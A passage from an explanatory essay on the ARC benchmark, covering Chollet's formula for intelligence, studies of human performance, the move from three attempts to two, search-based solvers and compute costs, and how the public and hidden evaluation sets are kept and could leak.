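- IS₀ is the intelligent system before it starts to learn the task, and ISₜ is the same system at step t of its learning.
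- dataₜ is what the system receives at step t, namely a situation, its own response and any feedback.
- Σₜ means the sum over all the steps.

GD is the developer-aware difficulty described earlier, the share of the solution that is missing from both the starting system and the simplest program that fits the demonstrations. P measures priors, the share of the solution that the system already contains. Irrelevant knowledge adds almost nothing to P, so a large system does not necessarily have a high P for a given task.

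E is the share that the data supply, and it counts only information that is relevant to the solution and new to the system. Suppose a fast learner and a slow learner go through the same 100 steps, and the fast one absorbs everything it needs in the first ten. The other 90 add nothing to its experience, but all 100 count for the slow learner. Chollet's formula therefore penalises a system for learning slowly, but not for going through steps that give it no new information.

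The three fractions then go into the formula for intelligence:

```
I = Avg     { ω_T · θ_T · Σ_C [ Prob(C) · GD / (P + E) ] }
    T in scope
```

T is a task, and the scope is the range of tasks that the formula averages over (Avg). θ_T is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω_T is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. C is a curriculum, one possible sequence of situations, responses and feedback during learning, and Prob(C) is its probability. The sum Σ_C includes only the curricula after which the system reaches θ_T, so a system that succeeds only some of the time gets a lower result. Chollet also gives a version that uses the highest skill a system can reach instead of a fixed level.

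For a single task, we can set the value and the skill level to 1 and assume there is one curriculum, which is certain to lead to success. The formula is then GD / (P + E). Suppose the shortest solution is 100 bits long and two systems, A and B, solve the task. B studied many similar tasks beforehand.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits of the solution in the system at the start | 20 | 70 |
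| Bits gained from the demonstrations | 20 | 20 |
| Bits still missing, as the difficulty formula counts them | 60 | 10 |
| P, E and GD | 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 | 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11 |

The bits in each column happen to add up to 100. They don't have to, because the difficulty depends on the simplest program that fits the demonstrations, not on everything the demonstrations contain.

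A's result is 13.5 times B's, although they gave the same answer. B's earlier study lowers its result in two ways, by increasing its priors and by reducing the difficulty that remains. With B's priors and A's difficulty of 0.6, B's result would have been about 0.67. The study counts as priors rather than experience because experience starts to accumulate only when the system begins to learn this particular task. B's result would be the same whether it learned its 70 bits from practice tasks or a programmer typed them in.

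The example also helps separate the two views of training. Suppose A's initial 20 bits are Core Knowledge. A blank system that acquires the same 20 bits from the training set, and otherwise does what A does, will also score 1.5, so training has only let it catch up with A. The stricter objection applies to the other 50 bits that B brings. An ARC score does not show how many bits a system brought with it, so two developers could report the same training set and the same score even if one had a system like A and the other a system like B.

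Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system. Gurevich's point that no program can compute H applies to all three fractions, and the numbers for A and B are invented. Chollet thought it generally impractical to quantify prior knowledge fully, and recommended comparing only systems whose priors are similar enough. ARC records whether a test-taker solved each task, not priors, experience or generalization difficulty, so A and B would both get full marks for this one. Instead of measuring these quantities, ARC restricts what test-takers can know and practise, which works only as far as test-takers start with similar knowledge.

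### People also arrive with experience

Adults who take ARC have spent decades counting things, looking in mirrors, tidying up and perhaps doing puzzles. It may seem unfair to count a machine's training against it while ignoring this experience. Chollet gives some support to this objection, because he thinks people acquire most of their skills and knowledge during their lives. He points out that evolution passes on information slowly and can record only the parts of the environment that stay stable for a very long time.

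Part of the reply is that most of a person's experience is irrelevant to the tasks. Knowing a language, a trade or a few hundred faces does not help anyone find the rule in a grid, and the formulas would give such knowledge almost no weight. But this reply does not cover experience with mirrors and counting, which is directly relevant to some tasks.

A better reply is that people have trained too, but on different things. Mitchell suggests that people "train" for abstraction by acquiring basic concepts, many of them in early childhood. Children learn about symmetry and number from ordinary life and use these concepts for many purposes besides grid puzzles. They do not learn which transformations are common in ARC or which colour is usually the background. A machine that learned the same concepts, from any source, would be in a similar position to a person, but one that had worked through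 a million imitation ARC tasks would have preparation that ordinary life does not provide.

The objection therefore works against the most extreme form of the stricter view, which would compare an adult with a network that has learned nothing. It also supports Chollet's decision to let algorithms acquire Core Knowledge from the training set, but it does not justify unlimited practice on imitations of the test.

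It is uncertain how much relevant knowledge people bring to ARC. An adult resembles system A if everyday life supplies 20 of the 100 bits in the example, and system B if it supplies 70. In the second case, solving the task is much weaker evidence of an ability to handle something new. People's success without practising ARC doesn't settle which case is true, because we would expect it in either one.

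## How people do without practice

Chollet's case for limiting practice depends on two claims: people can solve most of the tasks without practice, and practice would not raise their scores much. Several studies bear on the first claim, but only one bears directly on the second.

### The first testers

Chollet thought in 2019 that people could solve most of the tasks on their first try. His evidence was a check by three people with high IQs, who did not communicate. For every task, at least one of them found the answer, but Chollet did not report how many tasks each person solved. He offered the check only as proof that the tasks were feasible, and hoped to collect enough data later for proper statistics.

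Chollet and colleagues reported in 2024 that two people had also attempted the private tasks, scoring 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every task. The researchers did not say who the two were, but in the ARC-AGI-2 paper Chollet and colleagues attribute scores above 97% to people "at the higher end of the intelligence distribution", which suggests that the two were not typical.

### Three scores for one group of people

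It is easy to mistake figures like these for the score of an average person. Suppose four people each try the same five tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | solved | solved | solved | solved | | 80% |
| Ben | solved | solved | | | solved | 60% |
| Cem | solved | | solved | | | 40% |
| Dee | solved | | | | | 20% |

The four people found 10 answers in 20 tries, so their average score is 50%. At least one of them solved each task, so the share of tasks solved by someone is 100%. An organiser who wanted a strong panel might select Ana and Ben, who scored 80% and 60% and solved all five tasks between them. If a fifth person joined and solved nothing, the average would fall to 40%, but the share solved by someone would stay at 100%, because it can never fall when more people try the same tasks.

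Chollet's three solvers and the two testers of the private tasks were both selected panels. The members of each panel together solved 100% of the tasks, and the two testers individually scored 97% and 98%. Such figures can show that people can solve the tasks. But the argument about practice concerns people in general, so it needs an average score from people who were not selected for their ability.

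### Online workers on the 2019 tasks

Johnson, Vong and colleagues made the first estimate of this kind in *Fast and flexible* (2021). They recruited 95 people online and gave each person ten of 40 selected training tasks, with three attempts per task. People solved 83.8% of their tasks on average. The preprint's abstract gives this figure as 80%, and the conference version gives 84%. Each of 65% of the tasks was solved by more than 80% of the people who tried it.

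Forty tasks from the easier half of the public corpus are a narrow basis for an estimate. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested people on all 800 public tasks. They recruited 1,729 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and gave most of them five random tasks from either the training set or the public evaluation set. On average, 11.8 people tried each training task and 10.3 tried each evaluation task. Participants had three attempts per task and learned only whether each attempt was right. In the few tasks with several test inputs, they had to solve only the first, which is a little easier than the official rule.

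| Attempts allowed | Training tasks: average score | Training tasks: solved by someone | Evaluation tasks: average score | Evaluation tasks: solved by someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 96.8% | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 98.5% | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Three | 76.2% | 98.8% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

These workers solved slightly under half of the evaluation tasks on their first try, so Chollet's remark that people solve the majority of tasks that way was too optimistic for them. With the three attempts his rules allowed, they solved nearly two thirds, which fits his more modest statement that a typical person can solve most of the evaluation set without training.

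The averages are uncertain because many people left early, including 242 of the 946 working on evaluation tasks. LeGris and colleagues recalculated the three-attempt score and got 55.9% when they counted every task these people skipped as failed, and 68.9% when they counted them all as solved.

People's results also varied widely. On the evaluation tasks, 33.8% of participants solved everything they tried and 16.7% solved nothing. If everyone had the same 64% chance on each task, only about 11% would solve all five, and fewer than 1% would solve none. Some people left early and so tried fewer tasks, which makes both extremes more common, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Some of the variation may be in effort rather than ability. Participants received $10, plus a $1 bonus if they solved one randomly chosen task and described its rule adequately. LeGris and colleagues caution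 that the averages reflect what a Mechanical Turk worker typically does at that rate of pay, and that people might score differently under other conditions.

People did not always fail in the same way. About 32% of wrong answers on training tasks and 27% on evaluation tasks were grids of the wrong size. Roughly one in ten wrong answers was a copy of a grid already on the screen, usually the test input, perhaps because the person had given up. Wrong answers of the right size differed from the correct grid in about a fifth of the cells on average. Wrong answers varied more from person to person on harder tasks.

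### Testing people on ARC-AGI-2

Chollet and colleagues ran their own tests for ARC-AGI-2. Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 people, whom they describe as members of the general public, worked through candidate tasks on computers in a conference room in San Diego. Each was paid $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every task solved. The candidate tasks had 1,848 test inputs, and people made 13,405 attempts at them, of which 62% succeeded. Looking at a test input for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so a person who glanced at a task and skipped it could be counted as having failed.

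A candidate task for ARC-AGI-2 was kept only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. If a task had several test inputs, a person had to solve only one of them, whereas an AI system must solve them all. Chollet and colleagues report that every task in the finished benchmark's three evaluation sets was solved by at least two people, but that some tasks in the public training set did not go through full human testing. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, at least two people also completed each game in that benchmark.

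The 100% therefore results from how they selected the tasks. In the example with Ana and Ben, the two-person rule would remove tasks 4 and 5. The share of tasks that at least one person has solved would then be 100% by definition, and the average score would rise from 50% to 67% although nobody had improved. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, complains that ARC Prize's leaderboard makes the newer tasks look slightly easier by listing human scores of 98% for ARC-AGI-1 and 100% for ARC-AGI-2. The 98% is one person's score, while the post's author knows of nobody who has scored 100% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2.

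Estimating the average person's score on those tasks requires knowing how many people tried each one, and the sources give different numbers. Chollet and colleagues wrote in a May 2025 post that the average was about 9 or 10. Their paper gives a range of 2 to 10, and its totals work out to about 7.3 people per test input. The higher figure may come from dividing the 13,405 tries by the 1,417 tasks mentioned in the post, which gives 9.5, but that would count a person twice if a task had two test inputs.

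According to the forum post, about 4.8 people solved the average semi-private task, a figure estimated from a chart in the paper. If at least nine people tried each task, as the post assumes, the average person would score 53% or lower. If 7.3 people tried each task, the average would be about 66%. The paper reports success rates of 66% across test inputs and 75% when averaged by task, but these probably include the easier training tasks. The average person's score on the evaluation tasks is therefore probably between 53% and 66%, if people tried these tasks about as often as the others.

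This range could be too high, because the same results were used to select the tasks and to measure their difficulty. Suppose only one person in ten can solve a task. If seven people try it, there is a 15% chance that two or more succeed and the task passes. Its recorded success rate will then be at least two in seven, or 29%, nearly three times the true rate. The range could also be too low. As noted in the forum post, people who are paid $5 per solved task in a fixed 90 minutes earn the most by abandoning hard tasks quickly, and some might have solved more of them with patience.

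An AI result can look better or worse depending on the human baseline. The best competition entry of 2026 scored 91.25%, below the human panel's 100% but far above any of these estimates for the average person.

### Whether practice would help people

People average about 60% without practice, so they have plenty of room to improve. If they could reach 90% by working through the training set, ARC would partly measure practice in people too. Chollet did not expect work on the training set to improve people's scores on the evaluation set, but noted that this still needed testing. A proper test, which none of the studies described here ran, would randomly assign people to study the training set or not, then give both groups the same unfamiliar tasks.

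The closest evidence comes from *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026), a study in which each person received up to 75 training tasks. People had three attempts per task and learned after each attempt whether it was right. In the first experiment, 40 people recruited through a university job board solved 89.5% of the tasks on average while a researcher supervised them by video call. Everyone had the tasks in the same order, so any effect of practice can't be separated from differences in difficulty between tasks.

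For the second experiment, Ahn and colleagues recruited 233 people on Mechanical Turk, gave each person the tasks in a different random order, and allowed two hours. They analysed only the 220 people who solved more than ten tasks. This group solved 80.1% of the tasks they completed. This is higher than the 76.2% that LeGris and colleagues found for the training set, but leaving out the weakest participants raises the average. Ahn and colleagues also used only tasks whose output is the same size as the input, which prevented one common kind of error.

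As the session went on, people began drawing their answers to new tasks sooner, but they did not become more accurate. Ahn and colleagues scored each task from 1, for a correct first attempt, to 4, for three failed attempts. The average score got worse by 0.005 per task, or about 0.4 over a full set of 75. The researchers found no sign that earlier tasks helped people solve later ones, and suggest that people got more used to the interface and format without getting better at finding rules.

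Tiredness could have hidden some learning. People who have spent nearly two hours on puzzles, for 10 to 20 cents per correct answer, may try less hard than at the start. If practice improved their accuracy by a few percentage points and fatigue reduced it by slightly more, the result would be the same small decline. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue or lower motivation may have contributed. They also found that the people who sped up most did not reliably lose the most accuracy, which makes it less likely that people were simply rushing.

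We can also learn little from the experiment about longer or more deliberate practice. Someone preparing seriously could study all 400 training tasks over several weeks and look up the answers to the ones they got wrong. Because Ahn and colleagues chose tasks whose rules overlapped as little as possible, people had few chances to reuse a rule they had already found. The experiment therefore imitates ARC fairly well, since each ARC task is supposed to have its own rule, but it is a poor test of whether practice helps when tasks share concepts.

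Ahn and colleagues support their interpretation with earlier research in which training people's working memory did little to improve their general reasoning. But training working memory is different from practising the test itself. People do score better on Raven's matrices after training on them, as the previous section noted, and the same could be true of ARC. The evidence so far supports Chollet's expectation for a couple of hours of practice, but doesn't show whether it holds for longer practice.

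The other papers do not compare people's performance on earlier and later tasks. LeGris and colleagues gave each person only five tasks, so such a comparison could have shown little anyway. The ARC-AGI-2 study is more promising because each participant tried about 33 test inputs on average, the organisers assigned tasks at random, and the data are public. Analysing task order would also help to interpret the claim in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) that people can solve all of ARC-AGI-2 "with no prior training". Participants arrived without training on ARC, but they completed an interface tutorial first, and most had seen dozens of tasks by the end of the session.

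### Familiarity with screens, games and puzzles

Adults bring more to ARC than everyday experience with counting and mirrors. All the participants in these studies could use a computer, and many had presumably played tile games, used drawing programs and solved puzzles that involve continuing a pattern. If that counts as practice, none of the studies measured people without it.

Being used to screens probably helps people draw the answer more than it helps them find the rule. In the second experiment by Ahn and colleagues, the tasks people found hardest were not those with the largest grids or those that needed the most changes to the grid. People spent longer looking at the hard tasks before they started to draw. This suggests that the main difficulty was working out the rule, and experience with screens would not help much with that.

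Experience with puzzles is a more serious possibility, because it could teach people what kinds of rule to expect. The ARC-AGI-2 study provides some evidence against this. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between participants' performance and their reported experience with puzzles, programming, mathematics or technology. However, people don't rate their own experience very accurately, and even those who reported little had probably met some puzzles at school or in magazines. If a little experience is enough and everyone had it, comparing participants would show no effect.

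People's mistakes suggest that they share expectations about the rules. In one of Ahn and colleagues' tasks, which asked people to complete a rotating pattern, 54 people got it right on the first attempt, while 71 gave one of the same three wrong answers. Ahn and colleagues think such errors come from assumptions that help people learn quickly from a few examples, and that Core Knowledge may be one source of these assumptions. But they did not measure Core Knowledge, and people could have learned the same assumptions from puzzles. To tell which, researchers would need to test people who grew up with few screens or printed puzzles, and none of these studies recruited such a group.

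## Why three attempts, and why later two

ARC's rules let the people in these studies try each task more than once. Under the 2019 rules, a test-taker, human or machine, may submit up to three answers for each test input, and after each one learns only whether it is correct. Chollet allowed more than one answer because a task may be slightly ambiguous and a test-taker may make a mistake when entering a grid. He considered three attempts enough to deal with both problems.

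### A task with two reasonable answers

Here is an invented task whose demonstrations fit two rules:

```
Demonstration 1          Demonstration 2          Test

1 0 0      1 0 0         3 0 4      0 0 4         6 0 7 7      ? ? ? ?
1 0 2  ->  1 0 0         3 0 4  ->  0 0 4         6 0 7 7  ->  ? ? ? ?
1 0 2      1 0 0         0 0 4      0 0 4         6 0 0 0      ? ? ? ?
```

In each demonstration one shape stays and the other disappears. The shape that stays is the taller of the two, and it also has more cells. In the test grid the column of 6s is taller, but the block of 7s has more cells, so the two rules give different answers:

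```
Keep the taller shape      Keep the shape with more cells

6 0 0 0                    0 0 7 7
6 0 0 0                    0 0 7 7
6 0 0 0                    0 0 0 0
```

A solver cannot work out which of the two rules the author had in mind. A solver who notices both can only guess with one attempt, and will be right half the time. With two attempts, the solver can try both rules and will always be right. The author could have prevented the ambiguity with a third demonstration that put a tall, thin shape next to a short, wide one, but authors do not always notice the second rule.

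Some of the ambiguity is deliberate. When it launched ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that certain tasks are explicitly ambiguous and require two guesses, and that the second guess also allows for unintended ambiguity and mistakes in the data. This is hard to reconcile with the report on the 2024 competition, in which Chollet and colleagues wrote that the output should be "fully inferable". *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* describes an earlier suspicion that some tasks had several valid solutions, and surprise at the organisers' statement that this was sometimes by design. Deliberate ambiguity does little harm if a task has exactly two sensible readings, because a good solver can find and submit both. With three sensible readings and two attempts, even a perfect solver fails a third of the time.

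### What an extra attempt is worth

The value of another attempt depends on why the first one failed:

| Test-taker | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the rule but slips in 10% of grids | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Must choose between two equally plausible rules | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Has a 5% chance on each attempt | 5% | 9.75% | 14.3% |
| Guesses blindly at a 3x3 grid | 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion | 3 in a billion |

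The first and third rows assume that attempts are independent. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Someone who slips in 10% of grids will slip twice in a row 1% of the time and three times in a row 0.1%.

Large grids make the third attempt more useful. A solver who gets one cell in a thousand wrong has a 67% chance of getting every cell of a 20x20 grid right with one attempt, 89% with two and 96% with three.

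The blind guesser gains almost nothing from extra attempts, since it would need ten million for a 1% chance at the 3x3 grid. Extra attempts help only a solver that has already narrowed the possibilities to a few, but that solver may not understand the task well. The solver with a 5% chance per attempt nearly triples its score with three attempts, without reasoning any better.

In practice, attempts are rarely independent, because someone who has misunderstood a task is likely to misunderstand it again. LeGris and colleagues found that about 8% of people's wrong second and third attempts exactly repeated an earlier answer. Most of the benefit comes from the second attempt, which raised accuracy by 13.3% in the study by Ahn and colleagues, while the third raised it by a further 4.0%.

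### The change to two

The first ARC competition, which ran in 2020 on the machine-learning website Kaggle, followed Chollet's rule. Each program could generate three candidate answers per test input, according to *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023), which used the same limit for people and machines on its own ARC-style tasks. In February 2024, *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* still described a limit of three.

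The limit fell to two with ARC Prize 2024, which opened on 11 June that year. *MADIL* (Ferré, 2025), a paper on a system that took part, mentions that ARC Prize lowered the number. ARC Prize's leaderboards have used two ever since, and its rules for 2026, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, require exactly two outputs for every test input.

The organisers do not seem to have given a reason for dropping the third attempt. Their report on the 2024 competition states the new limit without comment, and the ARC-AGI-2 announcement explains only why two guesses are better than one. One possible argument, based on the table, is that going from three attempts to two lowers the score of the careful solver with occasional slips by less than one percentage point, but lowers the score of the solver with a 5% chance by about a third. Two attempts are also enough for a task with two readings.

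The change makes it easy to mistakenly compare scores that allowed different numbers of attempts. The 2025 announcement says all its scores allow two attempts, but it gives the average person's score on ARC-AGI-1 as 64.2%, which LeGris and colleagues found with three attempts. They found 60.2% with two. The 2024 report lists single-attempt scores for several commercial models, such as 18% for OpenAI's o1-preview, in the same table as scores for systems that had two attempts.

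### No feedback between competition answers

Under the 2019 rules, a test-taker learns whether each answer is right before giving the next. *ARC-AGI Dataset*, a guide to the 2024 files, shows that a competition entry instead lists its numbered attempts for each task in a single submission file, so the program must commit to its second answer without knowing whether the first was right.

This matters because the extra attempt can be used either to correct a slip or to try another rule. A person who hears "incorrect" can check the grid for a slip, then look for another rule if there is none. A program without feedback must decide in advance which problem to guard against. In the task with the two shapes, it might use its two attempts to give one answer for each rule, but get a cell wrong in the answer that follows the intended rule. It would then fail even though it had found that rule.

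Chollet also saw feedback as a way to test hypotheses, and thought even three attempts with feedback were too limiting. He suggested letting the test-taker keep requesting new test inputs and getting feedback on its answers until it could reliably solve the task. Its score would depend on how much feedback it had needed. The later rule, which allows two answers without feedback, is further from this idea than the original rule was.

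Scoring has also changed. In 2019 and in the 2020 competition, a task counted only if all its test inputs were solved. The 2024 rules, which a competitor copied into *Business Understanding*, give a point for each correct test output and divide by the total number of outputs. *Business Understanding* (2025) describes the same method for the following year. The 2026 wording is unclear because it awards a point "for that task" but then averages over test outputs. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a paper about training open models for ARC-AGI-2, describes a third method, which averages the fraction of test inputs solved in each task over all tasks.

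Suppose a set has only two tasks. A solver gets the single test input of the first one right, and one of the two test inputs of the second:

| Scoring method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Test outputs | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Average of the fractions | (1 + ½) / 2 | 75% |

Real differences are smaller because most tasks have one test input. Chollet and colleagues found that 68% of the candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2 had one test input, 29% had two and the rest had three or four. But a difference of a few points between years may still come from the scoring rather than the systems.

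### Thousands of candidates, a few answers

The attempt limit covers only the answers a solver submits, not those it considers. Every task comes with the correct outputs for its demonstrations, so a program can test any number of possible rules on them without using up an attempt. Chollet expected this, and the solver he sketched in 2019 would search for programs and use the best three to produce its answers.

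Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tried a version of this in June 2024 with OpenAI's model GPT-4o. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes how the model first wrote about 5,000 Python programs for each task, each meant to carry out the hidden rule. Greenblatt's software ran them on the demonstration inputs and compared the results with the correct outputs. It then showed GPT-4o the 12 most promising programs with their outputs and asked for corrections, which yielded about 3,000 more programs. From the programs that got every demonstration right, the software took the three most common answers to the test input as the submission.

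The limit on attempts matters in the vote. If 20 programs get every demonstration right, 11 of them might produce one answer, six another and three a third. A solver with three attempts can submit all three answers, but one with two must leave out the least common, even if it is correct. This seldom mattered for Greenblatt's system, which solved 50 of 100 public evaluation tasks with three submissions and 48 with two. On 100 training tasks that Greenblatt had set aside, the score fell from 72% to 70%.

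The number of programs mattered much more. With one version of the prompt and no corrections, generating 1,024 programs per task scored 30%, and generating 2,048 scored 34%. Greenblatt estimated that each doubling added about three percentage points. The number of submissions stayed the same, so all the improvement came from a larger search.

The 50% result came from a sample of 100 tasks. The organisers later reported that Greenblatt's entry scored 42% on the public evaluation tasks and 43% on the semi-private ones.

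Greenblatt points out that 6,000 random Python programs would almost never include a correct one, so GPT-4o's programs must already have been close to the right rule rather than blind guesses. He concedes that some tasks have a detail that is hard to work out but has only a few sensible options, such as which of two colours to use. A solver can succeed on those tasks by submitting each option.

Other systems also produce many candidates and submit few. Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes a system that improves its programs over several generations, then runs the two that did best on the demonstrations to get its two answers. Tiny Recursive Models, small neural networks, predict the output grid without writing a program. According to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), the usual procedure makes about 880 altered copies of each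 test input by rotating, reflecting and recolouring it. The network solves each copy, and the software then reverses the alterations and ranks the answers mainly by how often they occur.

A solver that ranks candidate answers can fail because the right answer is not among them, or because it ranks a wrong answer higher. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) distinguishes these failures by reporting how often the answer with the most votes is right and, occasionally, as a diagnostic, how often any of 1,000 candidates is right. If ARC allowed 1,000 attempts, the second figure would be the score. With only two or three attempts, a solver must choose among its candidates without seeing the hidden answer.

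### Cost as a second limit

A developer can still run a larger search when the number of answers is limited. This would not help in the task with the two shapes, because both rules fit the demonstrations however many programs the solver tries. But if the only difficulty is that the right program is rare, a solver that generates more programs is more likely to find it, and it can usually rule out the wrong ones by checking them against the demonstrations.

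Chollet and colleagues concluded in their 2024 report that a score now reflects both a method and its computing budget. They estimated that an approach like Greenblatt's could reach 85% by generating, testing and correcting about 100 million programs per task, at a cost of millions of dollars for 100 tasks. Greenblatt's own figures lead to roughly the same estimate. Going from 8,000 programs to 100 million takes between 13 and 14 doublings, which at three percentage points each would raise a score of 42% to about 83%. But Greenblatt warned that the trend cannot continue indefinitely, since it would eventually pass 100%.

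Search doesn't require a language model either. The winner of the 2020 competition used brute force, trying combinations of ready-made grid operations, and solved about 20% of the private tasks. The organisers later found that 49% of the tasks had been solved by at least one team that year, and that all of these teams had used some form of brute force. The organisers left the tasks solved in 2020 out of ARC-AGI-2's evaluation sets.

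In *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, Mitchell asked how much brute-force computing a method can use before it violates the spirit of ARC. Ferré considers generating large numbers of programs with language models a form of brute force. His own system searches narrowly and can find complex solutions in under a minute on one ordinary processor, but it scored only 7% in the 2024 competition. Using little computing therefore doesn't make up for a low score, and a useful comparison needs to include both measures.

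The competitions have always capped computing. In 2024, an entry had 12 hours on a single graphics processor, or about $10 of computing. At first the organisers presented the cap largely as a practical matter. ARC Prize's *day 1 update* said that Kaggle imposed resource and cost constraints, and that the organisers had to "pick a starting line somewhere". A second leaderboard allowed up to $10,000 in fees for commercial models. Despite roughly a thousandfold difference in computing, the best scores in 2024 were close, at 55.5% on Kaggle's private tasks and 53.6% on the second leaderboard's semi-private tasks.

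In December 2024, Chollet reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks within the $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing (quoted in Willison, 2024). Three months later, ARC Prize announced that it would publish an efficiency figure with every score, starting with the cost per task. It acknowledged that brute-force search could eventually solve ARC with unlimited resources, but argued that intelligence means finding the solution efficiently.

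Cost per task is a rough measure, but it shows differences that the score doesn't. The announcement put o3's cheaper result at $200 per task. For 100 tasks that would be $20,000, twice the limit Chollet had said it met, so at least one of the figures is doubtful. People cost $17 per task, but most of this was the fee for turning up, and ARC Prize thought $2 to $5 was closer to what people need. For commercial models, the current policy in ARC Prize's *ARC Prize Verified* uses retail prices, which companies set themselves. It also caps each run at $10,000.

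Greenblatt objected to tight limits for a different reason. A system that can do a task at ten times the cost of human labour will probably do it for much less within a few years, so a test that excludes expensive systems gives less warning of coming capabilities. This is a good argument against a strict cap, but not against publishing each result's cost, which shows readers what is possible and how expensive it still is.

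Chollet's formula for intelligence also leaves out the cost of computing. It counts priors and experience, and a solver that tries 100 million programs on the same demonstrations gets no more experience, in his sense, than one that tries a hundred. In 2019 he mentioned that researchers might add computing efficiency to the formula, but he thought efficient use of information was the more useful goal at the time. The later emphasis on cost therefore extends his definition.

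In the Kaggle competition, limited computing time can make it hard to use even the second attempt. By 2026, entries had 12 hours on four graphics processors to answer about 340 test inputs. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* calculates that the open model Qwen3.8-27B can produce about 21 million tokens (pieces of text) in that time, or 62,000 per test input. This is enough for one long attempt at each input but not for a second of the same length, so developers must choose between one long attempt and two shorter ones.

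These limits apply only to computing during the test. The best entry of 2026 scored 91.25% within the competition's limits, so an enormous search at test time cannot explain its result. But developers can train a model on ARC-like tasks beforehand until it needs little search. ARC Prize's policy for verified submissions does not limit the computing or money used for pretraining, and the cost per task does not include pretraining.

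## Public, semi-private and private evaluation sets

ARC's organisers keep three sets of evaluation tasks because limits on answers and computing are of little use if a system has already been exposed to the tasks. Anyone can download the public set, so only developers' restraint protects it. ARC Prize sends the semi-private set to AI companies that agree not to keep it. Competition entries are tested on the private set on a computer with no internet connection, and their developers never see the tasks.

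### Who can see each set

The public set may not be a fair test of language models, even if their developers show restraint. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* points out that many leading models have trained on data from GitHub, a code-sharing site that holds the answers to the public evaluation tasks.

A team can also train on the public set instead of using it as a test. According to the 2024 report by Chollet and colleagues, MindsAI, which had the highest score in the 2024 competition, did this. Its results on the public set therefore couldn't show how well it handled new tasks, but its 55.5% score came from the private set, whose tasks the team had not seen.

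A competition entry is a complete program that runs on Kaggle's computers without internet access. It can read the hidden tasks but cannot send them anywhere, and the team gets back only a score. ARC Prize said it cut off internet access to reduce cheating, reduce contamination (the spread of test tasks into training data) and increase confidence in the reported scores.

Companies like OpenAI do not let others run their best models on their own machines, so ARC Prize tests these models by sending the company tasks from the semi-private set. The company receives the demonstration pairs and test inputs but not the correct outputs. Withholding the outputs is weak protection, because a person who got hold of the tasks could solve most of them. ARC Prize therefore requires every provider to agree to "zero data retention", meaning the provider stores nothing from the test. It also keeps web search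 switched off, since a model's search query could put part of a task on the web. The set is called "semi-private" because ARC Prize acknowledges that some leakage is still possible.

In June 2026, ARC Prize declined to run its verified evaluations on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's policy let it keep all traffic for 30 days to detect misuse, according to the news article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic later introduced a system meant to give customers the same privacy as zero retention, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. ARC Prize's December results include a score for Claude Fable 5.2, so the two sides evidently found acceptable terms.

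### How the counts fit together

| | Public training | Public evaluation | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 corpus as released | 400 | 400 | none | 200 |
| ARC-AGI-1 since mid-2024 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

Lab42, which ran the 2022 and 2023 competitions, confirms on its page *What is ARC?* that the 2020 competition used only half of the 200 private tasks. The later competitions used the same 100. According to ARC Prize, the semi-private set of mid-2024 has 100 hand-selected tasks. They may well be the other half of the original 200, since the total is still 1,000, but ARC Prize does not say where they came from. A survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), still gives the private set as 200 tasks, the 2019 figure. The "800 tasks" on ARC Prize's page are the public ones.

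ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 training tasks, as the official download and the accompanying notes by Chollet and colleagues show. Their 2025 competition report instead lists 400, "imported from ARC-AGI-1". The two hidden evaluation sets grew from 100 tasks to 120, while the public one shrank from 400 to 120. Their ARC-AGI-2 web page mistakenly says that all the evaluation sets grew from 100 to 120.

### What a score gives away

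A developer can learn about a hidden task without seeing it. Suppose a solver scores 30 out of 100 on a hidden set. If its developer adds only a routine for mirror images and the score rises to 31, the set almost certainly contains a task that the routine solves. If the developer then adds a routine for sorting shapes by size and the score stays at 31, there is less reason to keep working on sorting. After a few hundred such trials, the developer has a rough list of the rules used in the set.

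A team that keeps only the changes that raise its score will gradually fit its solver to those 100 tasks, even without intending to. A dishonest team could go further and leak information about the tasks through its score, because its program can read them while it runs. For example, the program could leave one easy task unanswered if the first grid is square, and the team could then infer the grid's shape from the score.

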